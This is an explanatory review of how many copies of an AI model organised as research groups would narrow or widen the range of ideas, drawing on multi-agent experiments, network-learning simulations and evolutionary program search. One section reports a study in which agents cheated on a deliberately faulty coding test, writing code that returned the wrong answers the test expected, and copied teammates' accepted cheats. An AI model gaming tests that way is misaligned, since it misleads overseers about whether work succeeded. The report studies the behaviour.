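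The same gap could also arise without any loss of directions. If a model phrases every proposal in the same style, the proposals' embeddings may be closer together. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to the similarity of answers on unrelated topics, but they could not rule out an effect within a topic. Tang and Yang's design may also have distorted the result, because an idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie between them, and points near the middle of several papers are less spread out than the papers themselves.

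Bao and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could pick which of two hypotheses, both rated by the same scientist, that scientist considered more novel. Semantic distance, the kind of measure that embeddings provide, did little better than chance, and so did the other standard measures. The study tested novelty rather than variety, but its result is still a good reason not to treat distance between texts as distance between research directions.

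Published papers are also an imperfect measure of how varied human ideas are, because authors drop ideas that fail or that someone else publishes first, and journals reject work that repeats earlier results. This selection probably makes published papers more varied than the ideas people start with, although cautious reviewers may also remove some unusual ones. A fairer test would compare the models' proposals with those of many researchers who had just received the same papers and the same question.

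In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations", in which agents worked on the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and the papers' human authors reviewed the results. Reviewers of both papers said that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. These are only two cases, but they suggest that models' ideas differ from published papers partly because first ideas are being compared with finished research.

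### Whether copies would drop the same good ideas

The agents in the shadow evaluations ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing time for experiments, and they did all the engineering without human help. The human authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The ideas were not the main problem. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them within the first ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

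If copies share this habit, a wide range of initial proposals would not be enough. Even if five of a thousand copies chose the right direction, all five might abandon it after the same inadequate test. The coverage formula counts a direction as covered once a copy picks it, so it overstates how much a group of copies would explore.

### Copies as reviewers

A company could use other copies to catch such mistakes. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the reviewers may have the same faults as the copies whose work they check. They imagine ten safety papers by AI agents, each finding evidence that the next AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The ten results would be reassuring if they were independent, but if they all depend on one mistaken assumption about how models behave,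 they may amount to little more than a single result.

Standard statistics gives an idea of the scale. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the scores of n reviewers is only as accurate as averaging the scores of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen purely for illustration, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent reviewers. A thousand copies are worth 3.3, and no number of copies can exceed 1/ρ.

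Bowkis and colleagues argue this point without measuring the correlation. They also point out that human reviewers share biases. In Bao and colleagues' survey, for instance, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. A human panel would therefore not be a neutral check on the copies' taste.

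Shared errors matter less where an experiment can expose them. If a thousand copies wrongly believe that a change will make training faster, one timed run will correct them. Bowkis and colleagues consider safety research more vulnerable to shared errors than capabilities research because researchers can usually measure a capability directly. But even in capabilities research, somebody has to decide which experiments deserve the computing time, and no quick test can settle that.

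AI reviewers may also favour work like their own. Bao and colleagues asked AI judges to rate the novelty of hypotheses from 1 to 9. DeepSeek-R1 gave the model-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The researchers found no expert evidence to support these rankings. The judges also rated nearly everything as fairly good, while experts marked weak ideas harshly. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the experts' did not exceed 0.35 on any quality. The hypotheses came from many models, so this is a preference for machine-written ideas in general rather than specifically for a model's own.

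Such a preference can do harm because models' work often needs correcting. Epoch AI gives models some of its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to people (*We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

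The shadow evaluations suggest that a model can judge machine-written work harshly when it has a fresh context and a referee's instructions. Each agent could send its paper to a second agent that saw only the finished document and a conference review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made.

The criticism did little good. The agents answered serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the same basic approach. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. For a company with thousands of copies, separating the reviewer from the author may therefore matter less than giving the reviewer the power to stop a project.

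Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Ruling that out would require the copies to review strong human papers alongside weak ones, without being told which were which.

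## How discussion between copies changes the range of ideas

Copies of a model tend to have similar ideas even before they communicate. Once they can read one another's messages, each copy's next idea also depends on what the others have written. Several recent papers conclude that this makes groups of agents converge, but their detailed results are more mixed than their summaries suggest, and some kinds of discussion seem to widen the range of ideas.

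### How talking narrows a group

When copies discuss a problem, what each one writes becomes part of the others' context. This changes the probabilities of what each copy proposes next, usually making it more likely to propose something similar to what has already been written.

*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced VirSci, a system with a typical design. Agents with the profiles of real scientists first agree on a topic, then speak in turn. Each agent sees the team leader's summaries of earlier rounds, everything said so far in the current round, and papers found by searching for the previous agent's idea. It can refine that idea or propose another. At the end, the system keeps the three ideas in which the agents expressed the most confidence. The agents vote for one of these as the team's only output and take turns revising its abstract.

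Earlier text can also crowd out new material. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) traces where the concepts in one proposal came from as a team of agents revised it. The share from the previous version rose from 11.8% in the first round to 78.3% in the third. The share from newly retrieved papers fell from 17.6% to 5%, even though the agents received new literature each round. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

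Agents also defer to one another. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Chen, Zhao and Cohan) counted polite openings such as "Building on" and "Excellent point" in groups with a leader. These appeared in about 61% of sessions, and openings that signalled disagreement in fewer than 1%. In one session on reinforcement learning, the leader told one agent to discuss exploration and another to discuss scalability. Neither suggested anything else, and the final proposal combined the leader's themes. Some of this is obedience more than deference, since the leader had assigned the subjects.

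### What 10,000 research proposals show

Chen and colleagues collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 AI research topics, mostly from groups running on the model DeepSeek-V3. They ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each arrangement, and each session produced one proposal.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. Software converts each of the n proposals into an embedding and enters the cosine similarity of every pair in an n × n matrix, K. The eigenvalues of K/n, written $\lambda_i$, add up to 1 and show how the set's variation divides among independent directions. The score is

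$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the proposals are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the Vendi score is 1. If no two of the n proposals have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 proposals. When five doctoral students in AI judged which of two sets was more diverse, the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

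As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score, which measures variety, rose from 3.09 to 3.32, and it rose in 17 of the 20 topics. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 because the number of agents more than doubled while each session still produced one proposal. So the larger groups did not converge more than the small ones, but they were a poor use of agents, since more than twice as many produced only 7% more variety. The experiment did not test whether the 200 agents added to the 50 sessions would have done better as 66 more groups of three, which would be the useful comparison for a company.

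### Hierarchy and seniority

The personas that Chen and colleagues gave the agents made a larger difference. Leaderless groups of "first-year PhD students" had the highest Vendi score of the five arrangements, 8.08, and groups of senior experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. An AI judge gave the students' proposals 7.88 out of 10 for overall quality and the experts' 8.50.

These Vendi scores pool all 20 topics, so they partly measure how different the topics are. The gap within a single topic is smaller (2.76 against 2.20), and it is more relevant because a company with a hard problem wants different approaches to that problem. The judge also rated the experts' proposals as more novel than the students' (8.02 against 6.48), though less workable. Evidently, a group's ideas can look novel individually and still resemble each other.

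Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows ideas only in combination with hierarchy. In flat groups, senior personas produced slightly more varied ideas than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89). Switching between directive and exploratory instructions made no significant difference.

The comparison with leader-led groups supports this conclusion when ideas are scored within each topic. Three senior researchers talking as equals scored 3.09, while a leader with two collaborators scored 2.29. A large gap remained when the models' word choice was made more or less random. But when all topics are pooled, the leader-led groups score higher, 6.93 to 5.57, so the conclusion depends on the within-topic score being the right measure.

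Hierarchy is a less convincing explanation for the interdisciplinary groups, whose members differed in field but not in rank. Their neuroscience titles repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that models already favour proposals that connect separate literatures, and asking experts from several fields to work together may encourage more such proposals.

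### How much agents should see

Chen and colleagues also conclude that dense communication makes groups converge too early, but their follow-up experiments suggest the opposite. They compared groups in which all three agents could read the whole conversation with groups that used the nominal group technique, in which members write down ideas separately before discussing them. Human groups use this technique to stop early speakers from dominating.

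Senior personas scored 3.13 with full visibility and 2.67 with separate writing, and they scored higher with full visibility on all 20 topics. Junior personas scored almost the same in both formats, at 2.24 and 2.20. On another model, GPT-5.1, full visibility again scored higher, 2.82 to 2.53, although separate writing scored above the study's standard discussion format, at 1.66. The separate-writing format also had a leader who joined late, so the formats differed in more than visibility. Still, the study does not show that agents have fewer ideas when they see more of each other's work.

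Separate writing produced the most varied contributions at the start of a session, but it could still lead to final proposals that differ less from one session to the next. If three copies each write an idea alone and then merge the three, the result is a kind of average, and averages of several random draws differ less from one another than single draws do. If the group instead follows whoever speaks first, the final proposals may vary more between sessions. This explanation fits the scores, but the experiment did not test it.

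The two kinds of variety also diverged in another part of the study. Over the rounds of a session, the agents' contributions became more varied while the group's general direction settled. A company that runs one large discussion gets only the variety within it. If it runs a hundred small ones, it also needs their conclusions to differ, and a wide-ranging conversation in each group does not guarantee that.

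### Why tests of group size disagree

In VirSci, novelty peaked at teams of eight agents and five rounds of discussion, and declined beyond that. Su and colleagues scored each team's abstract by

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{HD \times CI}{CD}$$

where HD is its distance from the five most similar earlier papers, CD its distance from the five most similar later papers, and CI the average number of citations those later papers received. An abstract can therefore score well by resembling research that became popular. The measure correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of novelty, but it scores abstracts one at a time, so it cannot show whether two teams of eight would have the same idea. The agents also ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o.

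In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five people rate 4,541 ideas from teams of agents and 341 from human teams without knowing which were which. The tasks ranged from reducing plastic waste to deliberately odd problems about singing in the shower. Creativity, which the researchers defined as novelty multiplied by usefulness, averaged 0.297 for the agents and 0.151 for the people. But teams of six agents running on GPT-4.1 did no better than teams of three (0.271 against 0.280, a difference that could easily be due to chance). The larger teams' ideas were more novel but less useful. Human teams did not improve with size either.

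Discussion helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.212 without discussion and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed new ideas and compared them with old ones. Teams running on o3, a reasoning model, at its high-effort setting scored between 0.322 and 0.345 in every format, including no discussion. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do some of this deliberation internally. If so, copies of today's stronger reasoning models may gain less from discussion than older experiments imply.

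Chen and Zhang come closest to measuring what happens to a group's whole output. As their teams grew from two to eight agents, the share of ideas without a near-duplicate fell, while novelty compared with published papers stayed flat. The share of high-quality ideas was about 25% for teams of four to seven and about 20% for smaller and larger ones, but that peak could be noise because each team size had only five starting papers.

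The share of unique ideas fell partly because bigger teams produced more ideas, about 25 per round for a team of eight compared with 15 for a team of two, so each idea had more others it could duplicate. If any two ideas had a 1% chance of being near-duplicates, 87% of a set of 15 would be unique, but only 79% of a set of 25. The larger team would still have more unique ideas, about 20 compared with 13.

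Comparing teams with a single agent avoids the question of how to count team members. Chen and Zhang gave one agent the same kind of literature search as the teams. Its ideas were somewhat more diverse and novel than the teams' ideas, but lower in quality.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Variety across the proposals of 50 separate sessions | Slight rise from three agents to seven |
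| Su and colleagues | Novelty and likely popularity of a team's single abstract | Rise to a peak at eight agents, then a decline |
| Hu and colleagues | Human ratings of each idea's novelty and usefulness | No clear change from three agents to six |
| Chen and Zhang | Share of a team's ideas that have no near-duplicate | Decline from two agents to eight |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because extra agents can improve the one idea a team settles on, up to a point, while adding many repeats to the full list of ideas. Variety across the output of many groups matters most for whether copies open new directions, and only the first study in the table measured it. All the groups were also tiny compared with the thousands of copies a company could run, so none of these peaks is a sensible guide to the best size for a real research effort.

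### Long conversations without outside information

Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study of human teams, has also studied much longer conversations between agents. In his team's paper, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents conversed for 200 to 1,000 rounds. The agents had no task and received no outside information, apart from occasional random disturbances in one test.

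The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of the conversation soon stopped changing. In fifteen runs of 1,000 rounds, the average cosine distance between the second half of a conversation and its first ten rounds was 0.192. Separate runs were also fairly similar to one another. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen interventions, none of which reliably restored coherent variety. They changed the randomness of word choice, the length of replies, the prompts and personas, and the agents' memory, and used decoding and retrieval methods meant to prevent repetition. They mixed different models, used versions with fewer safety restrictions, reduced the agents' tendency to agree, and trained a model to be more diverse. They also varied the number of agents, switched to other multi-agent software, and added random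 disturbances every 30 rounds. At the highest randomness setting, Microsoft's Phi-4 model used about 36 times as many different words as at the lowest, but its conversations moved even less from their starting point. Training for diversity did make separate runs differ more from each other, but only because each run repeated its own kind of nonsense.

"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. A version of the Vendi score that adjusts for the number of items fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of the long conversations, so the range of ideas levelled off at a narrow level more than it shrank. Most of the interventions had only three runs per model, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

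A single model that kept responding to its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the effect does not require contact between agents. Kong and colleagues suggest that models increasingly retrieve and repeat patterns from the text they have already produced. In a small Llama model, they found components that did this more strongly as the conversation went on. If that is the cause, a company could not solve the problem just by isolating its copies, because a lone copy's range of ideas might also narrow as it worked for weeks from its own notes.

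In a research project, however, agents can usually run experiments, and a result may contradict what all of them expected. The studies above tested how agents discuss ideas, not how they revise them after an experiment, so they are better evidence about how agents choose what to try than about research as a whole. But new information helps only if the agents use it, and Chen and Zhang's agents took little from the new papers they retrieved.

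### How practices spread

Agents that share work can also pick up one another's methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a problem they could not solve.

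Some teams shared a record of their members' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a controlled version, Vaid placed one accepted cheat in the record, and the cheating rate of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 9% to 86%. The agents in each comparison had the same weights, so the difference came from what they read.

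Acceptance by the reviewer made agents much more likely to copy a method, but they also copied methods that had failed review. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Copies in a research group can therefore learn a bad method from a shared log of failed attempts, even though the log should stop them from repeating mistakes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No submission carried a label. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents who cheated was 12% after three rounds.

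Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Where the habit did spread, it carried over mostly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. A company can therefore prevent much of the carry-over by starting new copies for new problems, which it cannot do with human staff.

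These were small coding tasks with a deliberate flaw, whereas real research offers honest ways to succeed. But researchers also rely on automatic scores, so a trick that raises a score without improving the model could spread through connected copies in the same way. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

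## When separate groups find more than one connected group

The experiments on discussion between agents used small groups, so they don't help much in deciding whether to connect thousands of copies or keep them apart. Organisation theorists and philosophers of science have studied the same choice for human communities since the 1990s, mainly by simulating simple agents that search for a good answer and can see some of one another's results. In many of these models, communities that communicate more reach an answer sooner but are more likely to settle on a poor one. The reasons differ between models, and not all of them apply to copies.

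### Learning too quickly from one another

In an influential early model from 1991, the organisation theorist James March represented reality as a list of yes-or-no facts. Each member of an organisation starts with some right beliefs, some wrong ones and no opinion on the rest. The organisation also has a "code", its official set of beliefs. In each period, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifts towards the views of the members who are right more often than it is. The organisation ends up knowing more if its members adopt the code slowly, because correct minority beliefs can then enter the code before their holders abandon them. March called the search for new possibilities exploration and the use of existing knowledge exploitation, and argued that organisations tend to neglect exploration because its rewards are distant and uncertain.

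In a company of AI researchers, a shared log of accepted findings would work much like March's code. If every copy reads the log hourly and treats it as settled, the copies will soon abandon hunches that are unpopular but correct. March's members learned from one another only through the code. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) extended the model to people who learn from each other directly. A group can also slow its members' learning without keeping them apart. According to *Cautious Exploitation*, agents that revise their beliefs slowly search well in many settings, even if they nearly always choose the option that currently looks best.

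Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) shows how shared evidence can mislead a whole field. In its example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they favour, so two of them try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to point slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to between 0.18 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another trial.

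Zollman then simulated groups of three to ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's, but they took much longer. When he compared every possible network of six researchers, the fastest networks were fully connected or nearly so, while four of the five most reliable had only just enough links to connect all six researchers.

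Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with other settings and found that the ring's advantage appears only when learning is hard. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Large groups gained little from the ring even at Zollman's original rates. With 100 researchers, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while rings always found it but took 1,977.

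Group size helps in this model only because more researchers collect more data, so having a thousand copies does not necessarily help. If a company can afford only a few training runs, and the methods it is comparing differ by less than the random variation between runs, its thousand copies are in much the same position as Zollman's four researchers.

Isolation also has a limit as a remedy, since it protects a community from bad luck that strikes its members independently, but not from a habit that all copies share, such as dropping ambitious hypotheses after inadequate tests, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. A more direct remedy is for a company to order some copies to keep testing an idea that the others have dropped. Rosenstock and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which fully connected groups did better than rings once agents often tried the option they thought worse.

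### Getting stuck on the nearest hill

A group can also go wrong when every result it sees is accurate. David Lazer and Allan Friedman showed this in 2007 with an NK landscape, a kind of artificial problem borrowed from biology. A solution x is a string of N choices, each 0 or 1, and its value is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_i;\ K \text{ other choices})$$

The contribution $f_i$ of each choice depends on that choice and on K others, and the simulation draws these contributions at random. If K is 0, an agent can improve each choice separately, so the landscape has one peak and every uphill route leads to it. As K rises, the landscape becomes rugged and gains many local peaks, which are solutions that no single change can improve even though better ones exist. Similarly, in machine learning, a new training method may do worse than the old one until someone also changes the settings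 that suited the old one.

Lazer and Friedman's agents copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better than they were. Otherwise they changed one choice and kept the change if it helped. Fully connected groups led at first, but agents who could see only a few neighbours did better in the long run. In the connected groups, everyone had copied an early leader and was refining the same solution.

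Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite in an experiment with people. In 256 online sessions, groups of 16 searched a landscape with several peaks, and networks that spread information quickly did better than those that spread it slowly.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both findings by changing how agents copy. Slow networks did better when each of their 100 simulated agents looked at three others and copied the most successful, but fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among the three. In every network, copying the most common solution worked better than copying the most successful agent. Mason and Watts's participants were much more likely to copy a solution that two or three others shared, which fits this explanation.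 *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) also fits it, reporting 16 data science competitions in which participants adopted only solutions better than their own and slow networks found better solutions in every trial.

Copies with access to a scoreboard would probably behave more like Lazer and Friedman's agents, since Vaid's agents readily imitated whatever a reviewer had accepted. An operator can weaken this tendency without isolating the copies. In simulations by the philosopher Jingyi Wu, agents preserved more variety when they copied any neighbour doing better than they were, instead of the best one, provided they did not copy too often.

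People collaborate as well as copy one another. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) gave each of 16 agents one of 100 skills, which let it see some distant solutions that agents with other skills would miss. An agent could either copy the neighbour with the best solution or collaborate by asking what its neighbours' skills would reveal from its own current solution. Groups that mostly copied did best in a sparse network, and groups that mostly collaborated did best when fully connected. On rugged landscapes, the best solution in a fully connected group that only copied was worse than the best that the same agents found without communicating.

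Under these rules, an agent discovers nothing new by collaborating with a neighbour that has the same skill, because the neighbour sees only what the agent can already see. Identical copies working from identical contexts are in roughly this situation. They can still divide up labour and report results, but they miss the main benefit of a dense network in this model.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain outside such models. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, found that teams that interacted more were better at refining their work and those that interacted less were better at innovating, but called the differences modest. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied the networks of 16-person groups in a laboratory and found that tightly clustered members gathered more diverse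 information but proposed less diverse theories. A company might therefore let copies share data freely but develop explanations separately.

### Combining what separate groups have learned

In the cases described so far, separation has helped only by giving a community more chances to find one good answer. But some advances need two lines of work that no single group would have pursued together. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built such a problem into a game. Groups of six people mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virus, with 72 attempts each. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two paths, A and B. To go beyond the third step on either path, a group had to combine the third discoveries from both.

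In some groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every attempt. In others, the players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th attempt a player occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, but none completed both paths, because players who had advanced along one path had little reason to go back and start the other. Of the partly connected groups, 58.3% completed both paths, and all of those then combined them.

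Derex and Boyd's result does not necessarily contradict Mason and Watts's. Players in Mason and Watts's experiment could jump to any point on the map, so one lucky guess could free a group from a poor solution. In Derex and Boyd's, players had to work their way along each path.

Five of the twelve partly connected groups never combined the paths, and in three of those five, all three pairs had taken the same path. If each pair is equally likely to choose either path, all three will agree a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. Pairs of copies might share a strong preference for one path. If each had a 90% chance of choosing path A, all three would agree 73% of the time, and most groups would have nothing to combine even though the pairs were just as isolated.

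Too much separation can also be harmful. In simulations from *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), populations built the most complex technologies when they split into a moderate number of subgroups. Very small subgroups produced varied inventions but lost the complicated ones, because people sometimes learn a technique imperfectly and there were few others to learn it from. AI copies can save their code and results exactly, so they should lose less this way, and the best number of groups may be higher for them.

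### Diverse teams and teams of the best

The models above vary who talks to whom within a given set of agents. Lu Hong and Scott Page instead varied who was in the group, and argued in 2004 that a team of diverse problem solvers can beat a team of the best ones. In their model, agents take turns improving a solution, and each agent gets stuck at certain points. Hong and Page assumed that no agent always finds the best answer alone, and that someone in the pool can improve any answer short of the best. If the pool is very large, its top performers will all use nearly the same method and get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team will almost certainly include someone who can continue wherever another member gets stuck.

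The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this theorem is close to trivial. The "team of the best" amounts to many clones of one agent. The theorem assumes that this agent sometimes fails and that the random team can improve every answer except the best one, so its premises already contain its conclusion. Thompson also argued that the advantage of diverse teams in Hong and Page's simulation came from randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer has disputed this second claim.

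Thompson's objection makes the theorem a poor guide to hiring people, because a university can't appoint fifty copies of its best physicist. An AI company can run fifty copies of its best model, so the theorem's comparison between copies of the best problem solver and a more varied team describes a choice the company has. The theorem doesn't show how much the company would gain from the varied team. The company also can't assume that someone on the team will be able to improve any given bad answer, because copies with different instructions may all get stuck at the same point.

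Singer has since extended the case for diversity to AI. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep discoveries should come from diverse groups of AI agents instead of a single superintelligent agent. Such groups would consider more hypotheses, pursue unpopular ones for longer, and let some agents take risks while others check the evidence. Their example of an unpopular hypothesis is that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule this out, and most researchers turned to excess acid, but a few kept working on bacteria and were eventually proved right. Singer and Garzino Demo expect this kind of disagreement to be easier for AI agents than for people because agents have no personal friction to manage.

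They do not think a crowd of identical copies would be enough. They point out that a model criticising its own work will usually have the same gaps as critic and as author. They expect some benefit from randomness and different instructions, but want agents to differ in training data and architecture as well. Their argument is philosophical and draws on Zollman and on Hong and Page rather than on an experiment of their own, so objections to those results weaken it too. The point about shared gaps is the most secure because it does not depend on any of the disputed models.

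In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated scientists who all consult the same AI. Their 2025 model put 100 scientists on an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. In one version, a standard AI answered a query by passing on four of the 20 choices made by one of the ten most successful scientists. A personalised AI tried all 16 settings of those four choices and recommended the best one for the scientist who asked.

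The community using the standard AI improved quickly, then settled on poor solutions. Its members' choices also became similar faster than those of scientists without AI. The personalised AI worked best when scientists consulted it rarely. When they consulted it often, the community using it also settled too early, and a mixed community in which only half the scientists had access did best. On a much more rugged landscape, with K = 10, frequent use of the personalised AI helped.

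The standard AI in this model spreads the community's own successes, so it resembles a shared results log more than a shared set of weights. The mixed community's success supports keeping some copies from using the log. It is weaker evidence about identical copies, because the simulated scientists began at random points on the landscape and copies of one model would not.

### The hundred directions again

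The earlier example of 100 research directions shows why starting points matter. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose each group talks until it settles on one direction, and has the same odds of choosing each direction as a single copy would. The coverage formula then uses the number of groups instead of the number of copies.

| How the company organises 100 copies | Directions explored if all are equally likely | Directions explored if two favourites attract 45% each |
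|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty groups of five | About 18 | About 4 |
| 100 isolated copies | About 63 | About 11.5 |

Splitting one group into twenty is a large improvement when each direction is equally likely to be chosen. With the skewed odds, the twenty groups explore only the two favourites and about two other directions, so about sixteen of them duplicate another group's work.

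Discussion could make this worse. If each group of five adopts the most common proposal among its members, a direction outside the two favourites wins only about 0.3% of the time, and all twenty groups together explore barely more than two directions. If every direction is equally likely to be proposed, this voting rule doesn't change how many directions the groups explore.

Suppose the company gives each group different reading, so that each has its own pair of favourite directions. Each group is as narrow as before, with a 90% chance of choosing one of its two favourites, but together the groups explore almost 20 directions. Separation alone raised the total from one to four, and different starting points added about sixteen more. Separation therefore helps little unless the groups also start from different places.

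### When one connected group is the better choice

On a smooth problem, where small improvements lead to the best answer from any starting point, a connected group loses nothing if all its members work from the best solution so far. Making existing code run faster is often close to this. Each copy can build on the fastest version so far, and separate groups would mostly rediscover one another's improvements.

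Short deadlines also favour connected groups. Fully connected groups were ahead early on in Lazer and Friedman's simulations and in Derex and Boyd's game, and in Zollman's model they reached a conclusion in far fewer rounds. A company that needs a decent result soon may stop before separate groups overtake connected ones. Zollman adds that connected groups are preferable if the researchers' initial estimates are probably close to the truth.

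When experiments are expensive, a connected group can avoid running the same one twice, which matters most if the copies favour the same ideas. But expensive experiments also leave the group with little data, and in Zollman's model one unlucky result does the most damage when data is scarce. A company could have its copies share all their results but require a second test before any of them abandons a promising direction.

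Reliable evaluation makes sharing safer because false results are less likely to spread. The case for separation on a rugged problem remains, since Lazer and Friedman's agents measured every solution perfectly and still got stuck. A company cannot easily tell in advance how rugged a research problem is, because a connected group that has stopped on a low hill finds that no small change helps, just as it would at the top of the highest one.

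A project may not have to use one arrangement throughout. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulations, fully connected groups that collaborated first and copied later found solutions about as good as those of groups that only collaborated, and every member ended up with its group's best solution. AI copies without different skills to share could instead work separately at first, then connect once they have something different to compare.

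## Island models in evolutionary search with language models

In evolutionary search with a language model, the model rewrites computer programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones become the starting points for more rewriting. Many of these systems use an island model, which splits the programs among several populations, or "islands", that evolve separately and exchange programs only occasionally. These systems test whether separation helps with real language models instead of simulated agents, and the islands often all use the same model.

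### One population and its early leader

Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this approach well known in 2023 by finding new solutions to open problems in combinatorics. It evolved one function inside a fixed program, while its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite entire programs.

A common test is to place 32 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system starts with a trivial program. It shows the model this program, its score and a few other programs as examples, and the model returns an edited version. The evaluator runs the new program, checks the circles for overlaps and adds up the radii.

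The system must then choose which programs to edit next. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, describe an open-source system that often picks parents by rank. In a population of n programs, the program ranked r becomes the parent with probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1/r}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} 1/s}$$

With 100 programs, the best one is chosen as the parent 19% of the time, and one of the top ten is chosen 56% of the time. Suppose an early program arranges its circles in a hexagonal pattern and scores well. Its descendants keep the pattern, and after a few small improvements they fill the top ten places. More than half of all new programs then start from a hexagonal pattern, and the better ones push other designs further down the ranking. If the population has a maximum size, the other designs eventually drop out.

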